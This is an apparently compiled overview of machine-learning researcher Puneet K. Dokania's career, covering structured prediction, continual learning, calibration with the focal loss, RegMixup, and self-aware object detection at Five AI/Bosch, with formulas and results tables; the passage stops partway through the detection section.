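# Puneet K. Dokania: career and research from structured prediction to Oxford, Five AI and Bosch

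## Education and doctorate on structured prediction in France, to 2016

Puneet K. Dokania is a researcher in machine learning and computer vision who completed a doctorate in France in 2016 and has worked in Oxford since then, first at the university and later also in the car industry. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, and Dokania's work in it covers image labelling, the reliability of neural networks, and models that choose a car's path. The outline below is based on Dokania's own web page and, for the early studies and job dates, on The Org's *Puneet Dokania*, a third-party staff profile.

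| Years | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | Delhi College of Engineering | Bachelor's degree in computer engineering |
| 2011–2012 | ENSIMAG, Grenoble | Master's degree in informatics, with a thesis on predicting lane changes |
| 2012–2016 | CentraleSupélec and INRIA | Doctorate on structured prediction |
| 2016–2020 | University of Oxford | Postdoctoral fellow and senior researcher in Philip Torr's group |
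| 2020 onward | Five AI, a British automated-driving company that Bosch bought in 2022 | Research scientist, then head of Bosch's work on large driving models, with a continuing role in Torr's group |

### Delhi and Grenoble

While a student in Delhi, Dokania took research placements at the Indian Institute of Science in 2007 and the Indian Institute of Remote Sensing in 2008. According to The Org, the second involved noisy satellite data on vegetation and estimating forest heights from NASA measurements. He then wrote two image-processing papers with O. P. Verma, M. Hanmandlu and others. The first, from 2011, uses a search method based on bacterial foraging to find edges in images. The second, from 2012, uses a method based on ant colonies to improve colour images. His early papers appeared under the name Puneet Kumar or P. Kumar, so they are easy to confuse with those of his later supervisor,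 M. Pawan Kumar.

Dokania earned a master's degree from ENSIMAG, Grenoble's school of computer science and applied mathematics, and also worked in the eMotion team at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The 2012 thesis, on recognising from data that a driver intends to change lanes while the car is moving, became a 2013 conference paper with M. Perrollaz, S. Lefevre and C. Laugier. Dokania did not return to research on driving until Five AI.

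In *High-Order Inference, Ranking, and Regularization Path for Structured SVM*, Dokania (2016) traces the doctorate to a dinner in Grenoble in 2012, where Sriram Venkatapathy mentioned that Kumar had an opening for a student. Kumar and Nikos Paragios supervised the work at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Paris, and at INRIA from October 2012 to March 2016. Dokania credits Kumar with turning an inexperienced student into one who could do research independently, and describes Paragios as a guardian as well as a supervisor. Dokania defended the thesis on 30 May 2016 before a jury headed by Bill Triggs, with Carsten Rother and Stephen Gould as reviewers.

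### Structured prediction and the structured SVM

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers from examples, using a loss function to measure how bad a wrong answer is. The simplest models give one label per input, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog. Structured prediction produces many outputs at once that depend on one another, such as a label for every pixel of an image.

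Dokania explains the difficulty with the handwritten word ROSE, already cut into four boxes, one per letter. Each box can hold any of 52 characters, counting capitals and small letters. Classifying each box separately takes only 52 scoring functions, but it ignores patterns in English, where S often follows O and F hardly ever follows C. Treating each four-character string as its own class instead creates 52⁴ classes, about 7 million, each of which needs its own scoring function and training images.

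The structured SVM (SSVM; SVM stands for support vector machine) is a compromise between the two. It scores every pairing of an input with a candidate answer and returns the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ = the y that maximises w·Φ(x, y)

Here x is the input, the four boxes, and y is a candidate word. Φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, or features, describing how that word fits that image. The parameters w give one weight per feature, the dot means "multiply item by item and add up", and ŷ is the prediction. This is practical because each feature depends on either one box and its letter or a small group of linked letters, known as a clique. The score is then a sum over letters and cliques, and if the links form a chain or a tree, a standard algorithm finds the best word without trying all 7 million. Other patterns of links allow "graph cuts", which recast the problem as splitting a network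 in two by cutting connections with the smallest total weight. In general, though, the search is NP-hard (no fast exact method is known), so the designer has to restrict the links, restrict the penalties or accept an approximate answer.

Training solves this problem:

minimise over w: (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over y of [ Δ(yᵢ, y) + w·Φ(xᵢ, y) − w·Φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the n training examples, where xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ its correct output. Δ(yᵢ, y) is the loss for answering y when yᵢ is correct, and it is zero when the two match. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ, the regularization parameter, sets how strongly training penalizes large weights, which guards against fitting the examples too closely. If the loss counts wrong letters, the correct word ROSE has to outscore ROPE by at least one and RIPE by at least two. For each example, the largest shortfall is added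 to the objective as a penalty.

The loss itself is hard to minimise because a small change in w usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The bracketed expression can be used instead. By definition, the predicted word scores at least as high as the correct one, so adding the difference between their scores to the loss cannot lower the total, and neither can taking the maximum over all words. The penalty is therefore never below the true loss. It is also convex in w, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck.

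### Parsimonious labeling

The first contribution, which Dokania and Kumar published in 2015, concerns prediction when the cliques are large groups of pixels. Work on images usually turns the sign around and speaks of an energy, where low is good. In parsimonious labeling it has this form:

E(y) = Σᵢ θᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ over groups g of v(g) · δ(L(g))

The first sum adds a penalty θᵢ(yᵢ) for giving pixel i the label yᵢ. In the second, g is a group of pixels, v(g) is its weight, L(g) is the set of labels used in it, and δ is a "diversity", a penalty on sets of labels. A diversity is zero for a single label, never decreases when a label is added, and satisfies a version of the triangle inequality. The aim is to use few labels per region while still allowing real boundaries.

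In a small example, four labels form a tree with two pairs, l₁ with l₂ and l₃ with l₄. The distance between two labels is the length of the path between them, which is 6 within a pair and 18 across pairs. Dokania mostly uses the "diameter" diversity, which is the largest distance between any two labels in the set. With this measure, the penalty is 0 for a group that uses only l₁, 6 for a group with l₃ and l₄, and 18 for a group with l₁, l₃ and l₄. The older Pⁿ-Potts model gives the same maximum penalty for any disagreement, which tends to smooth away detail.

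The algorithm works up the tree from the leaves. Each leaf has only one available label, so the solution there is trivial. At each branching point, the algorithm keeps, for every pixel, the label from one of the branches below. This choice is a Pⁿ-Potts problem, for which a good approximate method already existed. If the penalties do not come from a tree, they must first be approximated by several trees.

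Dokania proves a limit on how far the result can be from the best one. For a tree whose edges shrink by a factor r at each level, the bound multiplies the group penalties of the optimal labelling by r/(r − 1) times the smaller of two numbers, the size of the largest group and the number of labels. With r = 2, 16 labels and large groups, that multiplier is 32. A bound of this size excludes very poor results but gives little indication of ordinary performance, so the experiments matter more. They compared the method with one by Ladický, Russell, Kohli and Torr that is based on which labels occur together. Two tests involved estimating depth from a pair of photographs (stereo), and two involved repairing damaged pictures.

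| Test image | Energy, parsimonious labeling | Energy, rival | Seconds, parsimonious labeling | Seconds, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba (stereo) | 1,387,300 | 2,117,804 | 773 | 306 |
| Teddy (stereo) | 3,196,400 | 3,256,200 | 2,918 | 1,392 |
| Penguin (repair) | 12,547,000 | 14,710,302 | 1,964 | 358 |
| House (repair) | 36,840,076 | 41,980,784 | 2,838 | 912 |

The new method reached a lower energy every time, but on Teddy the gain was under 2%, and it took from two to more than five times as long. On artificial grids it was both faster and better. Lower energy means only that the algorithm came closer to solving the problem as posed. Dokania judges the quality of the pictures by comparing them by eye.

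### Ranking with links between samples

Tuning the weights of such a model by hand soon becomes impractical, so the second contribution is about learning weights for tasks whose output is a ranking. For example, given photographs of people and an action such as jumping, the program should rank the photographs of jumpers first. The usual measure of such a ranking is average precision (AP). At the position of each relevant item, one calculates the share of items ranked so far that are relevant, and AP is the average of these shares. If two of four pictures are relevant, ranking them first and third gives an AP of (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, while ranking them third and fourth gives 0.42.

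An ordinary SVM has two weaknesses here. It minimises classification errors rather than maximising AP, and it scores each person separately, although people in the same photograph often do the same thing. An earlier method, AP-SVM, had fixed the first weakness. Dokania's 2014 work with A. Behl, C. V. Jawahar and Kumar addresses the second, and then both together.

HOB-SVM (high-order binary SVM) adds features for pairs of people in the same image, with weights that penalise giving them different labels. The model therefore produces one score for the whole collection, but a ranking requires one per person. To rank people, HOB-SVM computes the best total score with a given person marked as relevant and the best total with the same person marked as not relevant, then uses the difference as that person's score. Graph cuts make both computations fast. HOB-SVM trains on a weighted count of errors.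 HOAP-SVM (high-order average precision SVM) uses the same differences as scores but trains on AP itself, which makes the objective non-convex. Training therefore finds a local optimum that depends on the starting point, and Dokania starts from the HOB-SVM solution.

The test used PASCAL VOC 2011, a public collection with 4,846 images for ten actions, with half of the images reserved for testing. Mean AP, in per cent, was as follows.

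| Method | Links between people | Trains on AP | Cross-validation | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | no | no | 54.7 | 48.82 |
| AP-SVM | no | yes | 56.2 | 51.42 |
| HOB-SVM | yes | no | 57.8 | 51.88 |
| HOAP-SVM | yes | yes | 58.9 | 53.75 |

Both ideas help, and combining them helps more, with a gain of about five points over the plain SVM on the test set. For jumping, AP rose from 51.1 to 59.5. Dokania writes that HOAP-SVM beats SVM in all ten classes, but the accompanying table shows it ahead in only nine. For walking, it scored 55.1 against SVM's 56.7. In statistical tests, HOAP-SVM was significantly better than SVM for only six actions and than AP-SVM for four, while HOB-SVM was not significantly better than AP-SVM. The links can also make a ranking worse. In the ranking for reading, two people from the same photograph came fourth and fifth, though neither was reading.

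### All values of the regularization parameter

All these methods need a value for λ, and a poor choice produces a bad model. The usual practice, also followed in the ranking experiments, is to train with a few values and keep the best. The third contribution, SSVM-RP, instead computes the whole regularization path, which gives a solution for every possible λ.

Dokania did this work under Simon Lacoste-Julien in INRIA's SIERRA team in Paris. His stay lasted almost ten weeks according to the acknowledgements, but from 15 June to 15 September 2015 according to the chapter.

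The method uses the duality gap, the difference between the objective's current value and a computable lower bound on its minimum. A solution is good enough if its gap is at most a tolerance ε. The algorithm starts with λ large enough that a solution can be computed almost directly. It then lowers λ while holding w fixed, and the gap grows until it reaches ε. At this breakpoint, the algorithm resumes training from the current w until the gap falls to a set fraction of ε, then lowers λ again. The same w is good enough for every λ between two breakpoints.

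Dokania tested the method on a set of handwritten words, with 6,251 examples for training and 626 for testing. Training separately at 20 values of λ took at least 1,139 passes through the data, or about 57 per value. Computing a path with a guarantee took at least 1,786 passes. A shortcut that stops on an estimate of the gap needed only 1,071, but its solutions exceeded the tolerance at small λ. Once the path exists, further values of λ need no more training, so the guaranteed path would take fewer passes than separate training beyond about 31 values. The lowest test error also fell from 0.121 to 0.113 at the strictest settings, though both figures are optimistic because the best λ was chosen on the test set.

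Part of the speed came from the choice of training examples. The underlying algorithm, block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe, updates the model on one example at a time. The 20-value experiment took 1,139 passes instead of 1,615 when examples with large gaps were picked more often. *Minding the Gaps for Block Frank-Wolfe Optimization of Structured SVMs* also covers Frank-Wolfe training. A. Osokin, J.-B. Alayrac, I. Lukasewitz, Dokania and Lacoste-Julien presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2016.

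### Matching medical scans

The last contribution, joint work with Enzo Ferrante as equal first author and with Paragios, applies the same tools to medicine. Deformable registration bends one 3D scan until it lines up with another, such as a scan of the same patient at a different stage of radiotherapy. The program lays a coarse grid over the scan and picks one of 125 displacements for each grid point, balancing similarity between the scans against smoothness of the bending. Because no standard measure of similarity suits every tissue, the method learns a separate weighted mix of four such measures for each type of tissue.

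The training data contain outlines of organs drawn by specialists, but not the true bending, because no one knows what it was. Training alternates between finding the bending that best matches the outlines under the current weights and adjusting the weights so that this bending scores better than the others.

Dokania reports results on three datasets: eight head CT scans from four patients, five abdominal CT scans from one patient, and 18 brain MRI scans. The learned mix matched or beat the best single measure throughout, with the clearest gain on the sigmoid, a part of the colon. However, the abdominal test used only four pairs of scans from that one patient. The method also needs an outline of the organs in the first scan each time it is used. Such outlines are often available in radiotherapy but may not be in other settings.

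All of this work relied on features that people had designed. The ranking experiments, for example, described each person by 2,404 scores for poses and objects and 512 numbers for the overall scene. Deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn their own features, was already changing that. In reviewing earlier work on registration, Dokania notes the growing popularity of deep learning and cites a finding that learned features were at least as useful as conventional ones for aligning objects of the same class. Dokania's web page lists three papers under structured prediction, the latest from 2016, and nearly every title from 2018 onward concerns neural networks. By then Dokania had joined Torr's group in Oxford.

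## Research in Philip Torr's group at Oxford, from 2016

Torr's group began in 2005 at Oxford Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science in 2013. It has around 25 to 30 people at any one time, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*. Dokania joined as a postdoctoral fellow and later became a senior researcher, a title Dokania still uses alongside the job at Bosch. The two workplaces are closely linked through Torr, who holds a research chair that carries Five AI's name and was involved in the company as a founder or adviser, according to the University of Oxford's *Philip Torr*.

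The first Oxford papers were still about labelling every pixel in an image, but the training examples had labels only for whole images. The bibliography *Puneet K. Dokania* dates three such papers to 2016 and 2017. Two papers from 2018 moved further from the doctoral work. MAD-GAN trains several image generators to produce different kinds of picture, and FlipDial generates both sides of a conversation about an image. Most of the work described below is about what happens to a neural network when its data change, particularly whether it keeps what it learned earlier and whether its confidence remains reliable.

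### Forgetting and intransigence

A network that learns one set of classes and then another usually loses much of what it learned about the first. If its parameters are kept too close to their old values to prevent this, it cannot learn the new classes. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) called this second failure intransigence in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* and proposed measuring it separately from the first. Dokania was one of three joint first authors, with Arslan Chaudhry and Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan.

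Let a(k, j) be the test accuracy on task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k. Then:

forgetting of task j = best earlier accuracy on task j − a(k, j)

intransigence on task k = a*(k) − a(k, k)

Here a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference network trained on the data from all k tasks together. Suppose accuracy on the first task is 70% after learning it, then 80%, 60% and 50% after each of three more tasks. Forgetting is 30 points, the drop from the 80% peak to the final 50%. An older measure was the drop from the first figure to the last, which is only 20 points because it leaves out the temporary improvement. Either quantity can be negative, which means that learning one task helped with another.

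The paper's method, RWalk, adds a penalty to the training loss for moving important parameters:

loss on task k + λ Σᵢ (Fᵢ + sᵢ)(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ,old is its value after the previous task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to that parameter, so a high value means that a small change would alter the predictions a lot. These slopes shrink towards zero as training converges, however, and Fᵢ can then be tiny even for a parameter that mattered. The second score, sᵢ, makes up for this by looking at the whole course of training. At regular intervals, RWalk divides the fall in the loss due to the parameter by the resulting change in the network's output probabilities, then adds up the results. A parameter scores highly if it improved the loss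 a lot while barely disturbing the outputs. After each task, RWalk averages the new score with the old one, so distant tasks gradually count for less.

The tests split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten groups of ten classes. When testers specified which pair a digit came from, RWalk and two earlier protective methods all reached 99.3% accuracy. When they didn't, one of the earlier methods, Path Integral, fell to 57.6%. Its forgetting was only 0.11 but its intransigence was 0.80, meaning that it had kept the old digits but failed to learn the new ones.

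Storing a few old images improved accuracy. With ten images per digit on MNIST, Path Integral rose to 78.7% and RWalk reached 82.5%. With 25 per class on CIFAR-100, RWalk reached 34.0%, only 0.4 points above the earlier methods. On MNIST, the stored images alone raised a network with no other protection from 38.0% to 73.7%. That network matched the protected ones at about 20 images per digit, but on CIFAR-100 it needed 200 per class, or 40% of the data. Picking the images at random worked about as well as more elaborate selection.

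### GDumb and the field's benchmarks

In 2020, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania proposed *GDumb* (short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner"), which keeps only stored images from the stream. The sampler stores up to a fixed number of images. When the memory is full and an image of an under-represented class arrives, the sampler replaces a random image from the largest class with the new one. At test time, the learner trains a new network from scratch on the stored images, so there is no old network whose knowledge must be preserved.

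The paper tests GDumb in ten set-ups taken from other papers, using the same training settings throughout. The table gives a selection, with accuracy in per cent.

| Set-up | Images stored | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass through the data | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 |
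| CIFAR-100, repeated passes, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| TinyImageNet, repeated passes, task given at test time | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| TinyImageNet, repeated passes, task given at test time | 4,500 | 45.5 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, one pass, task given at test time | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

GDumb won by wide margins when each image arrived only once and the network had to choose among all classes. It lost badly in the 20-task test and did worse when the memory was small for the number of classes. The paper's summary, that GDumb leads in almost all the experiments, is therefore generous. The rival that scored 68.5 came from a 2019 paper by Chaudhry, Dokania and others.

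Their argument does not require GDumb to win every comparison, though. Specialised methods are supposed to build up knowledge from the whole stream, so if a network trained only on the stored images beats them, the benchmark gives little evidence that they do. Prabhu and colleagues blamed simplifying assumptions, such as sharp boundaries between tasks and hints about the task at test time. They also objected that the usual definition of "online" learning limits how often a method may use each image but ignores computing time. In their comparison, GEM, a well-known online method, took 5,238 seconds to train, while GDumb took 60 on a slower graphics card. The criticism of sharp task boundaries also applies to Dokania's earlier work, since the 2018 measures of forgetting and intransigence assume them.

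The computer vision conference ECCV accepted the paper for a talk, and other researchers soon used GDumb as a baseline. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) used it to study what a memory should hold, and found that drastically shrinking the images to fit more of them in raised final accuracy by 6% to 67%. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) accepted that GDumb was effective but called it "not a valid continual learning strategy", because it retrains from scratch instead of adapting. This is a fair description of the method, but it does not refute the argument about benchmarks, since Prabhu and colleagues had said that GDumb does not solve the general problem. *FETCH* (2024) raised a more practical difficulty, that licences or privacy rules may forbid storing raw images, and proposed a compressed memory instead.

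### RanDumb and learned features

GDumb left open the possibility that continually trained networks learn useful internal features, or representations, even if their final answers are poor. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, tested this by replacing the learned features with random ones. Dokania and Ozan Sener shared the role of adviser. The method, RanDumb, turns the pixels x of an image into the features

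φ(x) = (1/√D) [cos(ω₁·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_D·x), sin(ω_D·x)]

RanDumb chooses the vectors ω₁ to ω_D at random and fixes them before any data arrive. Multiplying the features of two images item by item and adding the products gives roughly exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), a similarity that falls as the images grow further apart. RanDumb keeps a running average of the features for each class and a record of how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, after correcting the distances for that variation. It stores no images and goes through the data once.

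In the strictest test, classes arrived one at a time. Accuracy in per cent was as follows.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| PEC, the best earlier method | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| VAE-GC, which learns its features | 84.0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| Network trained on all classes together, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

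The comparison with VAE-GC is the most direct test of learned features against random ones, and the random features gave higher accuracy on all four datasets. Removing either part of RanDumb lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-100, to 19.0% without the random features and to 12.0% without the correction for variation. On CIFAR-10, PEC was more accurate than RanDumb, and so was GDumb, which reached 61.2% in a test that allowed 1,000 stored images.

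Prabhu and colleagues also write that RanDumb closes 70–90% of the gap to joint training, meaning training on all classes together, but this figure is RanDumb's accuracy divided by the joint network's. The joint network is a weak baseline because it saw the data only once; with full training, ordinary networks get about 95% on CIFAR-10. The experiments therefore show that existing methods learn poor features from a single pass with little or no memory, but leave open whether good features can be learned this way. Prabhu and colleagues offer no theory of why the learned features are so weak. They suggest benchmarks that limit computing time instead of memory, a direction Prabhu and Dokania had already taken in two papers from 2023.

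A second set of experiments replaced the random features with those of a large network already trained on other images, without changing that network. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, this gave 64.9%, against 54.2% for SLCA, which keeps training the network as new classes arrive. RanPAC, which adapts the network on the first task only and then adds a random projection, reached 69.4%.

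*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) later applied the idea to networks of linked items, for which suitable pretrained models are hard to find. For images, *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) reports that guiding the choice of projections works better than choosing them at random. On ImageNet-R, with classes added five at a time, the guided method reached 84.6% and RanPAC 83.7%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong, RanPAC got 48.6%, while SimpleCIL, a plain comparison with class averages, got 68.9%. By 2026, simple classifiers on pretrained features were still strong, but a purely random projection was no longer the best choice and could make results worse. Dokania's own research on forgetting had by then moved to foundation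 models.

### Calibration and the focal loss

A classifier gives a probability to each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

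Suppose 60% of predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, while the other 40% have an average confidence of 0.65 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues investigated why neural networks tend to be overconfident. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. An answer is right as soon as the correct class has the highest probability, but the loss reaches zero only at p = 1. Training therefore keeps raising p for images the network already classifies correctly, which it can do by making the weights larger. Larger weights also make the network more confident in its wrong answers on new images. The researchers saw this happen in a network they trained on CIFAR-10.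 Late in training, its average loss on test images rose, and the misclassified images accounted for all of the rise.

They replaced cross-entropy with the focal loss, which other researchers had introduced in 2017 for object detection:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0, the focal loss is cross-entropy. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, cross-entropy is 0.105 and the extra factor is 0.1³, or 0.001, so the focal loss is about 0.0001. At p = 0.5, cross-entropy is 0.693 and the factor is 0.125, so the focal loss is 0.087. The loss at p = 0.5 is therefore about 820 times the loss at p = 0.9, compared with less than seven times under cross-entropy.

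The slope of the loss, which drives the updates, changes as well. For the last layer, it equals the cross-entropy slope multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

For γ = 3, this factor is about 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9, so the pressure to enlarge the weights nearly disappears once the network's confidence is fairly high. Below p ≈ 0.25 the factor exceeds 1, and the focal loss pushes harder than cross-entropy. The effect can also be seen as a reward for entropy, meaning probability spread over several classes, a view that *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) also sets out.

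The recommended version uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. The main alternative was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling.

| Data | Cross-entropy, before | Focal loss, before | Cross-entropy, after | Focal loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 4.35 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
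| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 17.52 | 4.50 | 3.42 | 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 15.32 | 1.76 | 5.48 | 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 17.92 | 6.92 | 2.39 | 2.19 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (text) | 7.37 | 9.19 | 2.62 | 1.83 |

With the focal loss, accuracy hardly changed on the image datasets, but the error rate on 20 Newsgroups rose from 26.7% to 28.0%. Temperature scaling closes most of the calibration gap between cross-entropy and the focal loss on several datasets, and on the sentiment data the focal loss was worse calibrated until it was scaled too. But temperature scaling is known to fail under distribution shift, where the focal loss has a further advantage. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, uncertainty estimates separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers far better with the focal loss than with cross-entropy, though for another network the two losses performed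 almost equally. Dokania later worked on calibrating object detectors at Five AI.

### RegMixup and distribution shift

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) dealt directly with distribution shift. It started from Mixup, a popular technique that trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup improves accuracy, but the network almost never trains on an unblended image with a definite label. As a result, its predictions are uncertain for nearly every image, and that uncertainty no longer distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

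RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to the loss on the blend, usually with equal weight. Training on clean images as well makes much stronger blending useful, so RegMixup works best with blends close to half and half, while standard Mixup works best when one image dominates. A half-and-half blend doesn't resemble any image in the data, and its label is split between two classes, so the network learns to be confident on clean images and uncertain on unfamiliar ones.

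The table below shows the main results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the chance, in per cent, that a picture of a house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 image; random scores would give 50.

| Training | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.14 | 76.60 | 96.00 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 87.53 |
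| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 96.72 |
| AugMix | 96.40 | 90.02 | 91.30 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.75 | 78.32 | 97.53 |

RegMixup keeps Mixup's gains in accuracy without its harm to detection. AugMix, which trains on images with random artificial distortions, is far more accurate on corrupted images, though Pinto and colleagues suspect that those distortions resemble the ones in the test. RegMixup did better than AugMix on two newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the much larger ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 76.60% to 77.68%, while the ensemble reached 78.22% with five times the computation. RegMixup makes training about 1.5 times slower than cross-entropy but adds no computation at test time. On ImageNet-A it more than doubled accuracy, but only from 2.76% to 5.96%, so distribution shift remained a largely unsolved problem.

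### Students and collaborators

Doctoral students were first or joint first authors of most of these papers. Dokania distinguishes the students he formally co-supervised with Torr, which included writing regular reports for them, from those who were close collaborators.

| Student | Relationship and period | Example of joint work | Next post, where Dokania gives one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan Chaudhry | Formal co-supervision, 2017–2020 | Riemannian Walk | DeepMind |
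| Viveka Kulharia | Formal co-supervision, 2017–2021 | Focal loss calibration | – |
| Jishnu Mukhoti | Intern, 2018–2019; formal co-supervision, 2019–2024 | Focal loss calibration | Founding member of Finster AI |
| Pau de Jorge | Formal co-supervision, 2020–2024 | Removing connections from a network before training | Naver Labs |
| Chen Lin | Formal co-supervision, from 2020 | Design of image augmentations | – |
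| Daniela Massiceti | Collaboration, 2016–2018 | FlipDial | Microsoft Research, Cambridge |
| Arnab Ghosh | Intern in 2017, then collaboration until 2019 | MAD-GAN | – |
| Amartya Sanyal | Collaboration, 2018–2021 | Stable rank normalization, which constrains a network's weights | – |
| Francesco Pinto | Collaboration, 2020–2023 | RegMixup | Google DeepMind |
| Ameya Prabhu | Collaboration, 2020–2024 | GDumb and RanDumb | – |
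| Alexandru Buburuzan | Collaboration, from 2025 | Inserting objects into driving scenes | – |

In December 2026, the Torr Vision Group listed everyone in the table except Buburuzan among its graduated doctoral students. Buburuzan was not among its 21 current graduate students either, so the basis of that collaboration is unclear. Dokania was not listed among the group's former or associate members, which is consistent with his still being a senior researcher there. The group has changed direction since 2016 and now describes its work as AI safety and AI for science.

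## Automated driving at Five AI and Bosch, 2020 to 2026

Five AI, or Five, began as a British start-up developing software for self-driving cars. According to Bosch, the German engineering company that bought it, Five AI was founded in 2016 and by 2022 had about 140 staff at six British sites, with headquarters in Cambridge. It initially worked towards Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself without human supervision within set limits, such as one city. By 2022 it was concentrating on a cloud platform for building and testing self-driving software. The platform analyses recordings from test cars, creates difficult scenarios and simulates how the software would respond.

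Five AI's links with Torr's group went beyond Torr's own position. The company's publication list includes GDumb, the focal loss paper, RegMixup and Riemannian Walk, which came out two years before Dokania joined. Anuj Sharma, who wrote a master's thesis with Dokania in 2017, later joined the company. Tom Joy started there as a research scientist in August 2022 while completing an Oxford doctorate, according to Joy's CV.

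The Org lists Dokania as a principal research scientist from 2020. By 2023 Dokania was director of research, according to slides by Dokania, Oksuz and Joy for *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. Dokania worked with Five AI's Oxford team and co-wrote ten of the 16 papers that the company lists as published in 2023 and 2024. The list includes both company and university research, so it doesn't show how much of this work Five AI paid for.

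Bosch and Five AI signed the purchase agreement in early April 2022 and did not disclose the price, according to AP's *Germany's Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five*. Bosch said that Five AI had chosen it over other, unnamed bidders. Bosch placed Five AI in its Cross-Domain Computing Solutions division and planned to merge the two firms' software environments.

In 2026 Five AI was still a wholly owned Bosch company based in Cambridge. It had won British government money for a new simulation tool, according to Zenzic, which promotes automated transport in the UK. The money comes from CAM Pathfinder, a programme worth up to £150 million until 2030, but Zenzic doesn't give Five AI's share. The tool will use Gaussian scene reconstruction to turn images of real roads into 3D scenes that a computer can display efficiently. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, will then vary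 the weather and lighting. The tool's first uses are more modest than the company's early aim of Level 4. They include advanced driver assistance, where the driver must stay alert, and Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but the driver may have to take over. Training and testing Level 4 systems is a later goal.

### Detectors that can reject an image

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Other software in the car uses the boxes to control steering and braking, so it needs a reliable estimate of how likely each box is to be correct. It also needs a warning when the whole scene is too unfamiliar or unclear for the detector to be useful.

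In the paper that accompanied the 2023 slides, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) combined these needs in one test, self-aware object detection. For every image, the detector must either accept it and return boxes with calibrated confidences, or reject it and leave the scene to a person. The test has a general setting and a driving setting, each with three groups of images:

- 45,000 images show familiar kinds of object but come from a different collection than the training images. The detector should accept them.
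- Three artificially corrupted copies of those images have effects such as fog, blur or noise. The detector should accept the mild and medium versions, but may reject the severe ones without penalty.
- 110,000 images contain none of the objects the detector has learned. The detector should reject them.

Researchers had previously tested whether a detector was uncertain about individual unfamiliar objects. These tests had no clear right answer, because training images contain many unlabelled objects that the detector has learned to treat as background. Oksuz and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty for the whole image, by averaging one minus the confidence of each of the three most confident boxes. If those boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the image's uncertainty is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or 0.3.

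With Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, this simple score was higher for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one 94.1% of the time in the general setting. Averaging over all boxes gave only 84.1%, probably because detectors return up to 100 boxes, mostly noise, for an image with a handful of objects. The researchers attribute the good result to detectors training on vast numbers of background regions, which keeps them from being confident about everything.

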